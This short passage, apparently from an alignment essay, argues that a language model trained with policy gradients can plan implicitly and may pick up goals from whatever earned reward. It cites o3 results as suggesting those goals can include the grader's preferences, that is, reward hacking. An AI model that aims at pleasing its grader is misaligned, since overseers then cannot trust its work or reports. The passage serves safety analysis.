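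The bandit example shows that the choice of algorithm matters less than either side suggests. A language model trained with policy gradients can write out several plans, predict the result of each and choose one, so it may act as a planner even if its developers didn't build one. Its aims would then depend on which considerations earned reward in training, and the o3 results suggest that these can include the grader's preferences.
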